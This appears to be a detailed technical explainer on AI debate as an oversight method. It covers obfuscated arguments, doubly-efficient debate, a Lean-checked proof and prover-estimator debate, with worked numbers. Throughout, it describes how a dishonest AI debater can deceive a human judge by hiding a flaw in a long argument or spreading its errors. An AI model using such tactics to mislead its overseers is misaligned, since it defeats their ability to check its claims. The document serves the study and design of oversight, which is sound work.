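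The 2020 rules also let debaters state probabilities, which at least allowed Bob to express his doubt accurately. Rewarding debaters only for winning would encourage overconfidence. If Alice gives a claim a 99.99% chance of being true when the honest figure is 98%, she looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest figure scores higher on average. The rules also let an answer depend on earlier ones. If Bob knows that exactly one of two claims is false but not which, he can give the first a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true.

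These changes make Bob's position coherent but don't help him find the flaw. In the chain version, his honest probability that a randomly chosen final step is correct is about 99.9999%. Unless the debate happens to reach the false step, his score will barely differ from that of a debater who calls the step certain. Prover-estimator debate later used stated probabilities for a different purpose.

Switching to another oversight method may not avoid the problem. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who splits a question into parts and gives them to copies of an earlier model. Barnes wrote in the comments that an obfuscated argument there corresponds to a split that includes questions the model can't answer. One can't always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the entire tree of questions.

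Barnes and Christiano put more hope in imitative generalisation, a way to check what a model has learned from data without debating it each time. Barnes explained it to Filan with pictures of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, a neural network may learn to recognise the snow. With imitative generalisation, the developer instead searches for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly, and also asks those people whether the instructions seem reasonable. An instruction to look for a grey, wolf-like dog would seem more reasonable than an instruction to look for snow.

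In a debate, instructions of this kind could permanently record that energy arguments tend to work better. Barnes said she knew of no version that seemed likely to work in practice. Nobody had found a form for them that was both understandable to people and as easy to train as a neural network.

### How often this would happen

Those who expect obfuscation often point to how easily it arose in these debates. The debaters made confusing claims about ordinary mechanics, without using cryptography or any other problem they knew to be intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose naturally in this work, and take that as a sign that training is likely to settle on it in some settings.

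Barnes did not have the evidence to claim that much. She told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone who practised could get good at making them. She said other people had no particular reason to believe this, though she was pessimistic herself. When a commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically. She added that models might be better at this strategy than people. There is no count of how many debates the strategy decided.

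The same commenter wondered whether the problem was specific to physics. Barnes suspected that an unfamiliar subject would make it worse. An argument about mechanics that avoids energy might strike her as odd, but she would have no such instinct about quantum physics. She told the commenter that the argument has to look suspicious to the judge, and that an expert who finds it suspicious but can't explain why doesn't help.

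A more hopeful reply is that an honest debater will often have a better argument of their own. Bob couldn't find the mistake in the argument about the pipes, but he could say that its conclusion would make perpetual motion possible. In the prime example, he could present a test with a short proof. If judges compared the two arguments as wholes, he might win both debates. Barnes and colleagues considered this but were reluctant to rely on it, because debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments. They also expected judges to get worse at weighing them as the subject became less familiar.

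Training might also help. Barnes pointed out to Filan that people often can't explain their intuitions, perhaps because they have never had much reason to. Debate rewards a model for reasoning in ways it can explain, so its knowledge may be easier to break into steps than a physicist's. This is still a hope, and it wouldn't help with the prime numbers, because no known way of reasoning finds the factors quickly.

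### What to look for when running a debate

A transcript in which Alice wins because her argument is obfuscated looks much like one in which she wins because she is right. Some signs should still make the person running the debate suspicious:

- Bob is confident that the main claim is false, but he gives all of its subclaims nearly the same probability.
- The disagreement shrinks with every round. At the top Bob was sure that Alice was wrong, and at the final step he says 99% where she says 100%.
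- When the same debate runs ten times, Bob attacks a different subclaim almost every time. If he knew where the flaw was, he would keep returning to it.
- Bob has a separate argument for the opposite answer, and Alice says it must be wrong but can't name a faulty step.
- A copy of Alice that has to assume the conclusion is false can't say which of her steps is most likely to have failed.

Any of these signs can also appear when the claim is true and Bob is bluffing, so they are reasons to stop relying on the verdict, but not to reverse it. To find out which of the two is happening, the developer needs to test the debaters on questions with known answers. If Alice often wins those debates with false answers, the developer can then check how accurately the judge decided the final steps. Many wrong decisions point to a problem with the judge. If nearly all the decisions were right, the debates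 are ending on true steps of false arguments, and a better judge would not change the result.

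## Running a doubly-efficient debate

An obfuscated argument works because Alice writes out only the small part of it that the debate reaches. Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) requires her to write out all of it. Bob then points to one step for the judge to check. The judge still answers a single question, but in the running example Alice has to write 970,299 steps instead of 297 subclaims.

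### The two efficiencies

A debate is doubly efficient if the debater on the correct side can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem alone, and if the judge has to answer the same number of questions however large the problem gets.

The 2018 theorem sets no limit on the debaters' computation, so a protocol could satisfy it even if the honest debater had to search through every possible solution to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to polynomial time but put no limit on the dishonest one.

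The name comes from research on delegated computation, where someone with a slow computer runs a program on a fast, untrusted one and wants to check the result without repeating the work. That research uses one machine instead of two debaters, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies this single-machine approach to AI safety.

The theory treats a task as a program with *T* steps, which can be instructions in ordinary language. In one example from the 2023 paper, a researcher wants to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires the human-judgement oracle. The oracle can also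 represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

### The protocol when every question has one answer

Alice claims that the program outputs "yes", and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice carries out the program and writes down the result of every step. This record is the full written argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and lists the earlier results that it depends on.
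3. The judge reads that step and those earlier results, and decides whether the step is correct given what Alice wrote. This takes at most one question to the oracle. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

The protocol is complete because, if the claim is true, Alice writes the true record, and every step Bob could name passes the check.

Soundness concerns the case where the claim is false. A correct record would then end in "no", so a record that ends in "yes" contains at least one wrong step. Bob runs the program himself and compares his record with Alice's. The first line where the records differ must be wrong in Alice's, because all the earlier results agree. Bob names that line and the judge rejects it.

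Bob has to choose the line carefully, because the judge only checks whether it follows from the earlier lines. Suppose Alice falsely records that paper 12 supports the modelling assumption, and later counts 66 supporting papers, including paper 12. The count is false, but it follows from what she wrote, so Bob loses if he attacks it. He has to attack the line about paper 12 instead.

A random spot check would be a poor substitute for Bob because it would almost always miss a single false step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that explains and extends the 2023 paper, makes a similar point about laws. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. An AI system could do the same, so the post suggests giving it an opponent with equal legal skill.

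The theorem for this protocol gives three bounds, in which O(...) means "at most some constant multiple of":

- The honest debater, whether Alice or Bob, needs O(*T* log *T*) time.
- The judge needs O(*l* log *T*) time, where *l* is the length of one question to the oracle.
- The judge asks the oracle O(1) questions, and here that means at most one.

The log *T* factors arise because it takes about log₂ *T* bits to name a position in a record of *T* steps. The length *l* matters more in practice, and it stays small only if each step depends on a few short passages. In a contract, one clause may depend on definitions in a dozen others, and the judge has to read all of them.

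An honest debater with the correct answer wins with certainty against any opponent, so honesty is a dominant strategy for that debater. Once training is done, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without human judges and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### A version in which the judge reads everything

The judge in this protocol looks up only a few lines of the record. The 2023 paper treats this as part of cross-examination, along with the right to question separate copies of a debater. It also gives a version without cross-examination, in which the judge has to read everything the debaters write. Alice can't hand over the full record in that version, so the debaters use repeated halving, as in the prime count. At each midpoint, Alice writes down the exact contents of the program's memory, and Bob says whether the error lies before or after it. At the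 end, the judge checks that the memory contents are in a valid form and that the one remaining step is correct.

For 970,299 steps, this takes 20 rounds. The judge's time is O(*S* log *T*), where *S* is the amount of memory the program uses. Alice writes only 20 snapshots, but both debaters still have to run the whole computation. Bob finds the faulty half by running the program from the start of the disputed stretch and from Alice's midpoint.

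With a single untrusted machine, the judge's time grows with *S*² instead of *S* under the best known method. Whether halving suits a human judge depends on the task. A snapshot of a numerical calculation may be a few numbers, but one of a research project would have to include everything established so far.

### When Alice also proposes the plan

So far, both sides have known the program in advance. The researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and leave the AI system to devise a plan, justify it and carry it out. Alice first writes the plan and its justification, which complexity theorists call a witness. The program becomes a set of instructions for checking the justification and executing the plan, and the debate continues as before, with the same bound on the judge.

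The bound on the honest debater's time applies only once she has the witness, so the theorem doesn't limit how much work it takes to find a good plan. A verdict against Alice here shows only that her plan or her justification failed. Another plan might still have led to the answer she gave.

### Sampling the answers of people who disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. The 2023 paper models this with an oracle that puts each question to a randomly chosen person, so it returns "yes" to a given question with some probability. The program's output is therefore random too. Alice's claim counts as true if the probability of a "yes" output is above 2/3, and as false if it is below 1/3.

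This gives Alice a new way to cheat. If 70% of reviewers would call a study flawed, both "flawed" and "not flawed" are plausible entries in the record. She could choose whichever answer helped her, study after study, without writing anything that looks wrong. The protocol therefore has her state a probability and makes the two debaters draw the answer together. Each step works like this:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes", for example 0.70.
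2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using a copy that hasn't seen the other's number.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43.
4. If the result is at most 0.70, the recorded answer is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
5. Bob can now stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. If he does, the judge puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 0.70, and Bob wins if it isn't.

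If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it. As long as one debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result in step 3 is also uniformly random, whatever the other debater picks. This depends on the copies being unable to coordinate, so a developer may prefer to have a computer generate the random number.

### The Lipschitz condition

The judge estimates each probability from a sample, so very small errors go undetected. Alice can therefore shift every probability slightly in her favour. Over a long program of *T* steps, shifts of about 1/*T* per step can add up to a large change in the result.

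To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the program to be *K*-Lipschitz. Let *M* be the program, *O* the oracle, and *O*′ any other oracle. For every input *x*, the condition is

|P[*M* with *O* outputs "yes" on *x*] − P[*M* with *O*′ outputs "yes" on *x*]| < *K* · *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying "yes" to any one question. If every answer's probability moves by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result moves by less than *K* points.

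The paper contrasts two ways a program could summarise a survey. A few errors make little difference if the program computes the average answer, but a single error reverses the result if it reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. According to the paper, asking for a statistic like the second one is almost meaningless when the answers come from people.

The number of answers that the judge collects is O(*K*²). To limit the total effect of the errors, each stated probability has to be accurate to within about 1/*K*, and estimating a share that precisely takes about *K*² answers. Every program with *T* steps meets the condition for some *K* of order *T*, but the judge saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds for the three versions are:

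| | Halving | Full record | Full record, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* | *K*² *T* log *T* |
| Judge's time | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* |
| Answers collected from people | at most 1 | at most 1 | *K*² |
| Honest debater wins | always | always | at least 3 times in 5 |

In the running example, √*T* is about 985, and the chain version's *K* is far larger. If each step's probability of "yes" drops from 100% to 99.9999%, the probability that all 970,299 answers are "yes" drops to about 38%, so *K* is close to *T*.

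In the evidence version, *K* depends on how close the votes can be. Suppose 66 of 99 papers certainly support the assumption, and the probability for each then drops to 99%. A majority still supports it almost every time. With only 50 supporting papers, the probability of a majority drops to about 61%. If the vote is that close at all three levels, the claim depends on 125,000 answers all being "yes", and *K* is about 125,000. Because the definition covers every input the program might receive, a majority rule has a low *K* only if close votes can't occur.

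### Why small errors can't decide the debate

The proof has to show that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Suppose first that the claim is true. Alice estimates each probability by simulating many human answers, and with high probability all of her estimates are accurate. If Bob stops the debate, the judge confirms her figure more than 98% of the time. If he doesn't, the record is equivalent to a run of the program with a slightly different group of reviewers. By the Lipschitz condition, this difference changes the result's probability by less than 1/150. Together, these bounds imply that Alice wins at least 63% of the time.

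If the claim is false, Bob estimates every step himself and stops the debate when Alice's figure is too far from his own. He catches large errors, and the judge almost always agrees with him. The errors he misses are so small that the same condition limits their total effect. Alice therefore wins at most 2/5 of the time. A majority verdict over about 130 repetitions is right 99% of the time.

In the proof, the judge collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. This number doesn't grow with *T*, but even when *K* is 1 it is about 19.9 million, roughly 20 times the 970,299 answers needed to run the whole program once with real people. One person giving one answer a minute would need about 166 working years to give all 19.9 million. The honest debater simulates about 79 million answers for every step.

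The proof requires the judge to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point, but a developer would accept less precision. About 400 answers are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, although the theorem doesn't cover this lower precision. In practice, as in the proof, a program twice as sensitive needs about four times as many answers.

### The computer-checked proof

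Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a proof of this theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. He called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper a "baby step", and said he did the project mainly to learn Lean 4.

In the code, Alice gives a probability at each step and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the program uses that probability to draw the answer, so the debaters don't have to generate random numbers. If he rejects, the program calls the judge and the debate ends.

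The code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists the remaining differences from the paper. The Lean proof counts only oracle queries as time and doesn't cover memory use. It uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem a little stronger. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting the Lean ones. The computer check makes a mistake in the proof very unlikely, but it doesn't show that a real task has a low *K* or that real reviewers answer independently of each other.

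### Why obfuscation disappears, and what that costs

If Alice has to write everything down, Bob can find any flaw with about as much work as she spent writing.

In the prime example, suppose Alice defends the false claim that *x* is prime by dividing up the possible factors. For a number the size of RSA-2048, she would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁸ divisions. She can't, so she can no longer use this argument and needs one short enough to write. Any such argument for a false claim contains a wrong line, which Bob can find by checking every line.

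In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as "doing away with recursion entirely" and call it a significant sacrifice. Their example is an AI system that writes a large change to a program while a second one reviews it. In a recursive debate, the first system only has to answer the criticisms the reviewer raises. In a doubly-efficient debate, it has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

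In the chain version of the running example, Alice writes 970,299 final steps and 9,901 lines that combine them. At 50 words per final step, that is about 49 million words. Bob has to check all of them, but the judge answers only one question. The evidence version is shorter because Alice writes out only the 287,496 final steps she relies on. If she supported each claim with 50 of its 99 subclaims instead of 66, she would need only 125,000 final steps.

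Alice also has to avoid careless mistakes, because a single wrong line gives Bob a win even if the claim is true. To have a 90% chance of writing 970,299 correct steps, she can make no more than about one mistake per nine million steps. A developer could reduce this problem by letting her check and correct the record before Bob sees it.

Mistakes by the judge cause a similar problem, because Bob chooses what the judge sees. If the judge wrongly rejects one true step in 10,000, a true argument of this length contains about 97 steps that would win the debate for a dishonest Bob, and he only has to predict one of them. The 2023 paper's random answers allow for disagreement between people, but not for questions that most people get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees are possible when the oracle is wrong on a limited set of questions. They also note that they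 may be overestimating how accurately debaters can predict human answers.

### How many bits the judge has to read

Whereas the 2023 theorem counts the judge's questions, *Debate is efficient with your time*, published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in February 2026, counts the bits that the judge reads. It defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits, of the input and debate combined, that the judge needs to read to reach a correct verdict whenever the honest debater plays perfectly. The length of the debate doesn't count.

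The bound of log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates comes from the same idea as the protocol above. The judge also needs at most *d* + 1 bits, where *d* is the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

In that construction, the debaters trace one path from the output back to a single circuit input. Suppose Alice says the output is 0. An AND gate gives 0 if either of its inputs is 0, so she points to the one she says is 0. An OR gate gives 0 only if both of its inputs are 0, so Bob points to one he says is 1. The judge reads the path and checks the circuit input where it ends.

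Which bound is better depends on the circuit's shape. For a million-bit input, a circuit with a trillion gates and a depth of one million gives a depth bound of 1,000,001 bits but a size bound of only 43 bits.

If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits under any protocol, because a judge who reads *b* bits can look in fewer than 2^*b* different places across all possible debates. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. In the chain version, if each final step is one input bit, the judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits, and 21 are enough by the depth bound.

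The main theorem is that problems with a debate query complexity of O(log *n*) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with some extra fixed information for each input length, and it is also what debates of polynomial length can decide if the judge has that information. So the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits to settle any problem that such a debate can settle. In the proof, Alice also writes out the calculation that the judge would normally make to reach a verdict after reading a long debate, and Bob points to one wrong step in it.

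This requires the judge's reasoning to be a circuit that both debaters know, and the debaters to have unlimited computing power. Neither is true when AI systems debate in front of a person. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings are hidden, and questions about human values as open problems. Counting bits also doesn't measure how hard a question is. A person might need an hour to decide whether a paper supports an assumption, even though the answer can be recorded in one bit.

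### When the full argument is out of reach

An AI system may be able to answer a question correctly without being able to write an argument that a person could check step by step. The post on obfuscated arguments considers whether this is possible. Under the extended Church-Turing thesis, a standard assumption in computer science, an ordinary computer can run any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so rewriting that reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check should make it at most polynomially longer.

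A human-checkable argument can still be far too long when its length is polynomial in the number of steps the AI system takes. If it needs the square of that number, a 10,000-step solution becomes an argument with 100 million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a more extreme case, in which the system uses rules of thumb learned from its training data. The only argument a person could check might then be about as long as the entire training set. The physicist who trusts a shortcut because it has worked on many earlier problems is in a similar position.

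The protocol therefore suits work that already consists of explicit steps, such as applying inclusion criteria to studies, checking a contract clause by clause or tracing a program. It suits answers based on experience much less well. A developer can test in advance whether a task is suitable by picking a hundred of the model's steps at random and asking the model to expand each one until a person could check every line. If the average expansion has 10,000 lines, an argument with 1,000 steps needs ten million. If the expansions don't end in questions that a person can answer, making the argument longer won't help.

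Soundness still holds in these cases, so the debate doesn't start to accept false claims. But it becomes less useful, because an Alice who can't write the argument loses even when she is right, and training gives her no reward for correct answers of this kind.

Alice could instead write a shorter argument and expand only the part that Bob disputes. Suppose that in the running example she can decide directly whether each of the 9,801 second-level subclaims is true, without going through the 99 final steps beneath it. She writes 9,801 answers, Bob disputes one, and she writes out its 99 final steps. The judge checks one of these steps. Alice writes 9,900 lines in total, instead of 970,299.

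But this is a recursive debate again, and the shortcut fails if Alice's own judgement can't settle the subclaims. The post models that judgement as a second oracle, which both debaters share and which can answer "I don't know". If it gives that answer for all 9,801 subclaims, Alice can obfuscate again, and Bob would have to expand every subclaim to find the false one, which again takes the full 970,299 steps.

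The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on, by giving her a similar one whose solution he already knows. In the prime example, he could multiply two large primes that he chose and ask Alice which interval contains a factor of the product. If she can't find it, she probably had no way of knowing that her original intervals contained no factors. The post reports that this works for some kinds of problem and fails for others.

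## Running a prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate goes back to recursion, so Alice again writes only the parts of her argument that the debate reaches. To deal with obfuscated arguments, it has Bob estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, which is easier than naming a false one. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

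Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, though neither the reviewer nor the programmer may know where. The reviewer's doubt is reasonable, and this protocol lets Bob express that kind of doubt as a number.

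A July 2026 revision corrects the first preprint and changes both the rewards and the definition of a stable argument. Anyone implementing the protocol should use the revised version.

### The rules in order

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, a depth *d*, and a number ρ (rho). The number ρ sets how fragile an honest argument can be before Alice risks losing reward for it. The reward ratio is *r* = 1/ρ, and it determines how much is at stake in each round. The debate then runs as follows:

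1. Alice says whether the claim is true or false.
2. Bob states the probability that it is true.
3. A random generator that neither debater controls draws "true" with the probability Bob stated, and "false" otherwise. If the result matches Alice's answer, she earns *r*^(*d*+1).
4. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
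5. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false answers.
6. The generator draws one combination from this distribution, and the agreed rule turns it into a 1 if the claim would hold and a 0 if it wouldn't. If Alice said "too low", she earns the stake times (result − Bob's earlier probability). If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
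7. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's joint distribution implies a probability for it, and this becomes the figure that she disputes in the next round.
8. Steps 4 to 7 repeat until there have been *d* splits. The stake is *r*^*d* in the first of these rounds and grows by a factor of ρ each time.
9. Alice says once more whether Bob's figure for the chosen subclaim is too low or too high. The judge then decides whether the subclaim holds. Alice's reward follows the formula in step 6, with the judge's answer as the result and a stake of 1.

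Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The judge answers one question per debate, as in the recursive game, but Alice now chooses which claim the debate turns to next. In the earlier protocols, her opponent usually made that choice.

Alice has to commit to "too low" or "too high" before the generator draws the answers. Otherwise she could look at the answers first and pick the direction that would be rewarded.

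The judge's question in step 9 needs a similar precaution. The last subclaim refers to a passage of the full written argument, and that passage doesn't exist yet. A copy of Alice that knows the original question but has seen none of the debate writes it for the judge. Suppose Bob gave the subclaim a probability of 0.9. An Alice who had followed the debate could say that 0.9 was too high and then write a deliberately bad passage. The judge would reject it, and she would earn 0.9. A copy that hasn't seen the debate doesn't know which way Alice has bet. It could write a bad passage every time, but then Bob could predict that and lower his probability.

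A joint distribution over nine subclaims covers 2⁹ = 512 combinations of true and false. Bob can also state it one subclaim at a time, giving each probability conditional on the earlier answers. A developer could get such estimates from a language model by sampling many answers, or from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "true" and "false".

### What makes an argument stable

One obvious way for Bob to cheat is to understate the probability of a true claim and hide the error by spreading it thinly over many subclaims. Suppose the claim is true only if all 99 of its subclaims are true, they all are, and Bob gives the claim a probability of 0.4. His subclaim probabilities have to be consistent with that figure, but they can still be very close to correct. If he says there is a 60% chance that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one, every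 subclaim gets a probability of about 0.994. Alice knows he is wrong, but whichever subclaim she picks, she can prove an error of only about 0.006.

Stability limits this trick. Let *z* be the correct answers to the *q* subclaims, and let *F* be the agreed rule. Now take any joint distribution in which each subclaim's probability is within ε of the truth, and draw a set of answers *z*′ from it. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution and every ε,

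P[*F*(*z*′) ≠ *F*(*z*)] ≤ ρ · ε.

Errors of at most ε in the subclaims produce an error of at most ρε in the claim. The answers don't have to be independent, so this bound holds however Bob coordinates his errors.

For rules that count subclaims, ρ is easy to work out. Suppose *m* subclaims hold and the claim needs *t* of them. To make the claim come out false, Bob has to turn at least *m* − *t* + 1 of the true answers false. His most economical method is to choose that many at random each time, which gives

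ρ = *m* / (*m* − *t* + 1).

| The claim needs | Subclaims that hold | Bob must flip | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 of 99 | 66 | 17 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 99 of 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

The second row shows the evidence version of the running example, and the last row shows the chain version. The margin matters more than the number of subclaims, since 99 papers with a two-thirds majority are nearly as stable as 9 with the same majority. A lower ρ is always better for Alice.

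Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a natural requirement when the final decisions depend on fuzzy human judgement. Researchers often repeat a meta-analysis with one study left out at a time, to see whether the conclusion depends on any single study. The number ρ is a stricter version of that test, because it also covers errors in several subclaims at once. It equals fractional block sensitivity, which a linear program can compute. The protocol never measures ρ, so Alice can still go ahead with a fragile argument, but she may receive a smaller reward for a correct answer.

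### One debate with numbers

In this example, a claim needs support from 5 of 9 papers, and 6 support it. From the table, ρ is 3, so the reward ratio is 1/3. The debate has depth 1, meaning Alice splits the claim once and the judge then decides about a single paper. The stakes are 1/9 at the start, 1/3 in the round with the nine subclaims, and 1 for the judge's question.

Alice correctly says that the claim is true. An honest Bob who knows this gives it a probability of 1, so the draw is certain to match her answer and she earns 1/9 (about 0.111). He then gives the six supporting papers a probability of 1 and the other three a probability of 0. These probabilities agree with his first one, so Alice earns nothing in that round. She also earns nothing from the judge's question, because Bob's probability for the paper she picks is correct. Her total is 0.111, the lowest Bob can make it.

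Suppose Bob says 0.4 instead. The draw matches Alice's answer only 40% of the time, so she earns 0.4 × 1/9 = 0.044 on average, which saves Bob 0.067. Alice says that 0.4 is too low and lists the nine papers, and Bob has to decide what to do about his lie.

He can correct himself immediately by giving the right probabilities for the nine papers. The drawn answers then always make the claim true, and Alice earns 1/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.2 and has nothing left to dispute in the last round.

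He can also stay consistent. To keep the claim at 0.4, he says there is a 40% chance that all six papers support it and a 60% chance that exactly two don't. There are 15 possible pairs, and he gives each a probability of 0.04. Each paper belongs to five pairs, so its probability of supporting the claim is 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.8. The drawn answers make the claim true 40% of the time, so Alice earns nothing on average in this round. She then picks one paper and says that 0.8 is too low. The judge confirms that the paper supports the claim, and she earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

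| Alice's average reward | Honest Bob | Bob says 0.4, then corrects himself | Bob says 0.4, then spreads the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (stake 1/9) | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Nine subclaims (stake 1/3) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Judge's question (stake 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.111 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

A compromise doesn't help him. Suppose Bob's joint distribution makes the claim true with probability *P*, and he spreads the remaining error as evenly as he can. Each of the six papers is then off by (1 − *P*)/3, and the two later rewards add up to

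(*P* − 0.4)/3 + (1 − *P*)/3 = 0.2.

*P* cancels out, so he loses 0.2 for the lie wherever he admits it. If he spreads the error less evenly, Alice picks the paper with the largest error and earns more.

These are averages. In the consistent case, Alice gains 0.2 when the drawn answers make the claim true and loses about 0.133 when they don't.

Alice earns less in the same debate if she lies. Suppose only 3 of the 9 papers support the claim and Bob knows it. If Alice says the claim is true, Bob answers with a probability of 0 and stays truthful afterwards, so she earns nothing. If she says it is false, she earns 0.111, since her argument is just as stable in that direction.

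### Why Bob can't outrun his first lie

A longer debate gives Bob more rounds in which to shift the error downwards, but the proof shows that this never reduces his loss. The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, and stability prevents him from shrinking the error by more than that factor.

Let *a*₀ be the error in Bob's first probability, and let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the largest errors he makes about any subclaim in the first, second and third rounds. An honest Alice knows all the correct answers, so she always bets in the right direction and picks the subclaim with the largest error. By stability, errors of at most *a*₁ in the subclaims can move the claim by at most ρ*a*₁. Bob's gain in the first round, compared with being honest throughout, is therefore at most *r*³(ρ*a*₁ − *a*₀). Since *r* is 1/ρ, this equals *r*²*a*₁ − *r*³*a*₀. For a debate of depth 3, his gains are:

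| | Bob's largest possible average gain from lying |
|---|---|
| First answer | *r*⁴*a*₀ |
| Round 1 | *r*²*a*₁ − *r*³*a*₀ |
| Round 2 | *r* *a*₂ − *r*²*a*₁ |
| Round 3 | *a*₃ − *r* *a*₂ |
| Judge's question | −*a*₃ |
| Total | −(*r*³ − *r*⁴)*a*₀ |

Every later error appears once as a gain and once as an equal loss, so only the first error is left. For any depth, the total is

−(*r*^*d* − *r*^(*d*+1)) · *a*₀,

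which is negative whenever ρ is above 1 and Bob's first probability was wrong. In the worked debate, this is −(1/3 − 1/9) × 0.6 = −0.133, the difference between 0.244 and 0.111. The sum printed in the paper has the wrong sign and index on the judge's term, but the result is correct.

So an honest Alice earns at least *r*^(*d*+1), or 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however much computing power Bob has. In the evidence version of the running example, if the developer rounds ρ up to 4, the stakes for a debate of depth 3 are 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice is then guaranteed a reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.004, for an honest, correct answer.

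The 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving inverts the reward ratio, giving it as a number above 2 that multiplies the stake in each round. In both forms, the ratio is meant to ensure that wherever Bob gives up his lie, the stake is large enough to make up for what Alice lost earlier.

### What Bob says when he can't find the flaw

So far Bob has known all the answers. Obfuscated arguments are difficult because he doesn't know them. In that case, it matters that he gives a joint distribution over the subclaims instead of a separate probability for each one.

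Suppose Alice falsely claims that a statement is true and splits it into 99 subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and both debaters can only guess which. Bob has another reason to believe that the statement is false, such as the Miller-Rabin test in the prime example, so he gives it a probability of 0. He also says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 98/99, or about 0.99, of being true, which is consistent with a probability of 0 that all 99 are true.

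Without a joint distribution, he would struggle to give probabilities that Alice couldn't exploit. If he treated the subclaims as independent and gave each one 98/99, the chance that all 99 hold would be about 37%. That contradicts his first answer of 0, and Alice could earn a reward by saying that 0 was too low. To bring that chance close to 0, he might lower every figure to 0.9. But then Alice could pick any subclaim, say that 0.9 was too low, and earn about 0.09 on average from the judge's question.

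With the joint distribution, Alice has no profitable bet. Suppose the judge decides one of the 99 subclaims directly, and she says that Bob's 98/99 is too low. In 98 cases out of 99, the subclaim is true and she earns 1/99. In the remaining case, it is false and she loses 98/99. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she bet the other way.

The same strategy works at every depth of the chain version. After the first round, Bob has committed to a probability of 98/99 for the subclaim Alice chose. When she splits it, he says there is a 98/99 chance that all 99 parts hold, and that otherwise exactly one is false. Each part is then false with probability 1/9,801, and after a third round each final step is false with probability 1/970,299. Almost every debate ends with the judge confirming a true step. In the recursive game, Alice won outright for a false claim when this happened. Here, if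 she bet that Bob's figure was too low, she gains about one millionth of the final stake, and she loses all such gains in the rare debate that reaches the false step.

When Alice guesses the direction of Bob's errors, she is betting at fair odds, which Brown-Cohen and Irving loosely describe as doing no better than a coin flip. She can be right 98 times out of 99 and still gain nothing overall, because the one loss is 98 times as large as each gain.

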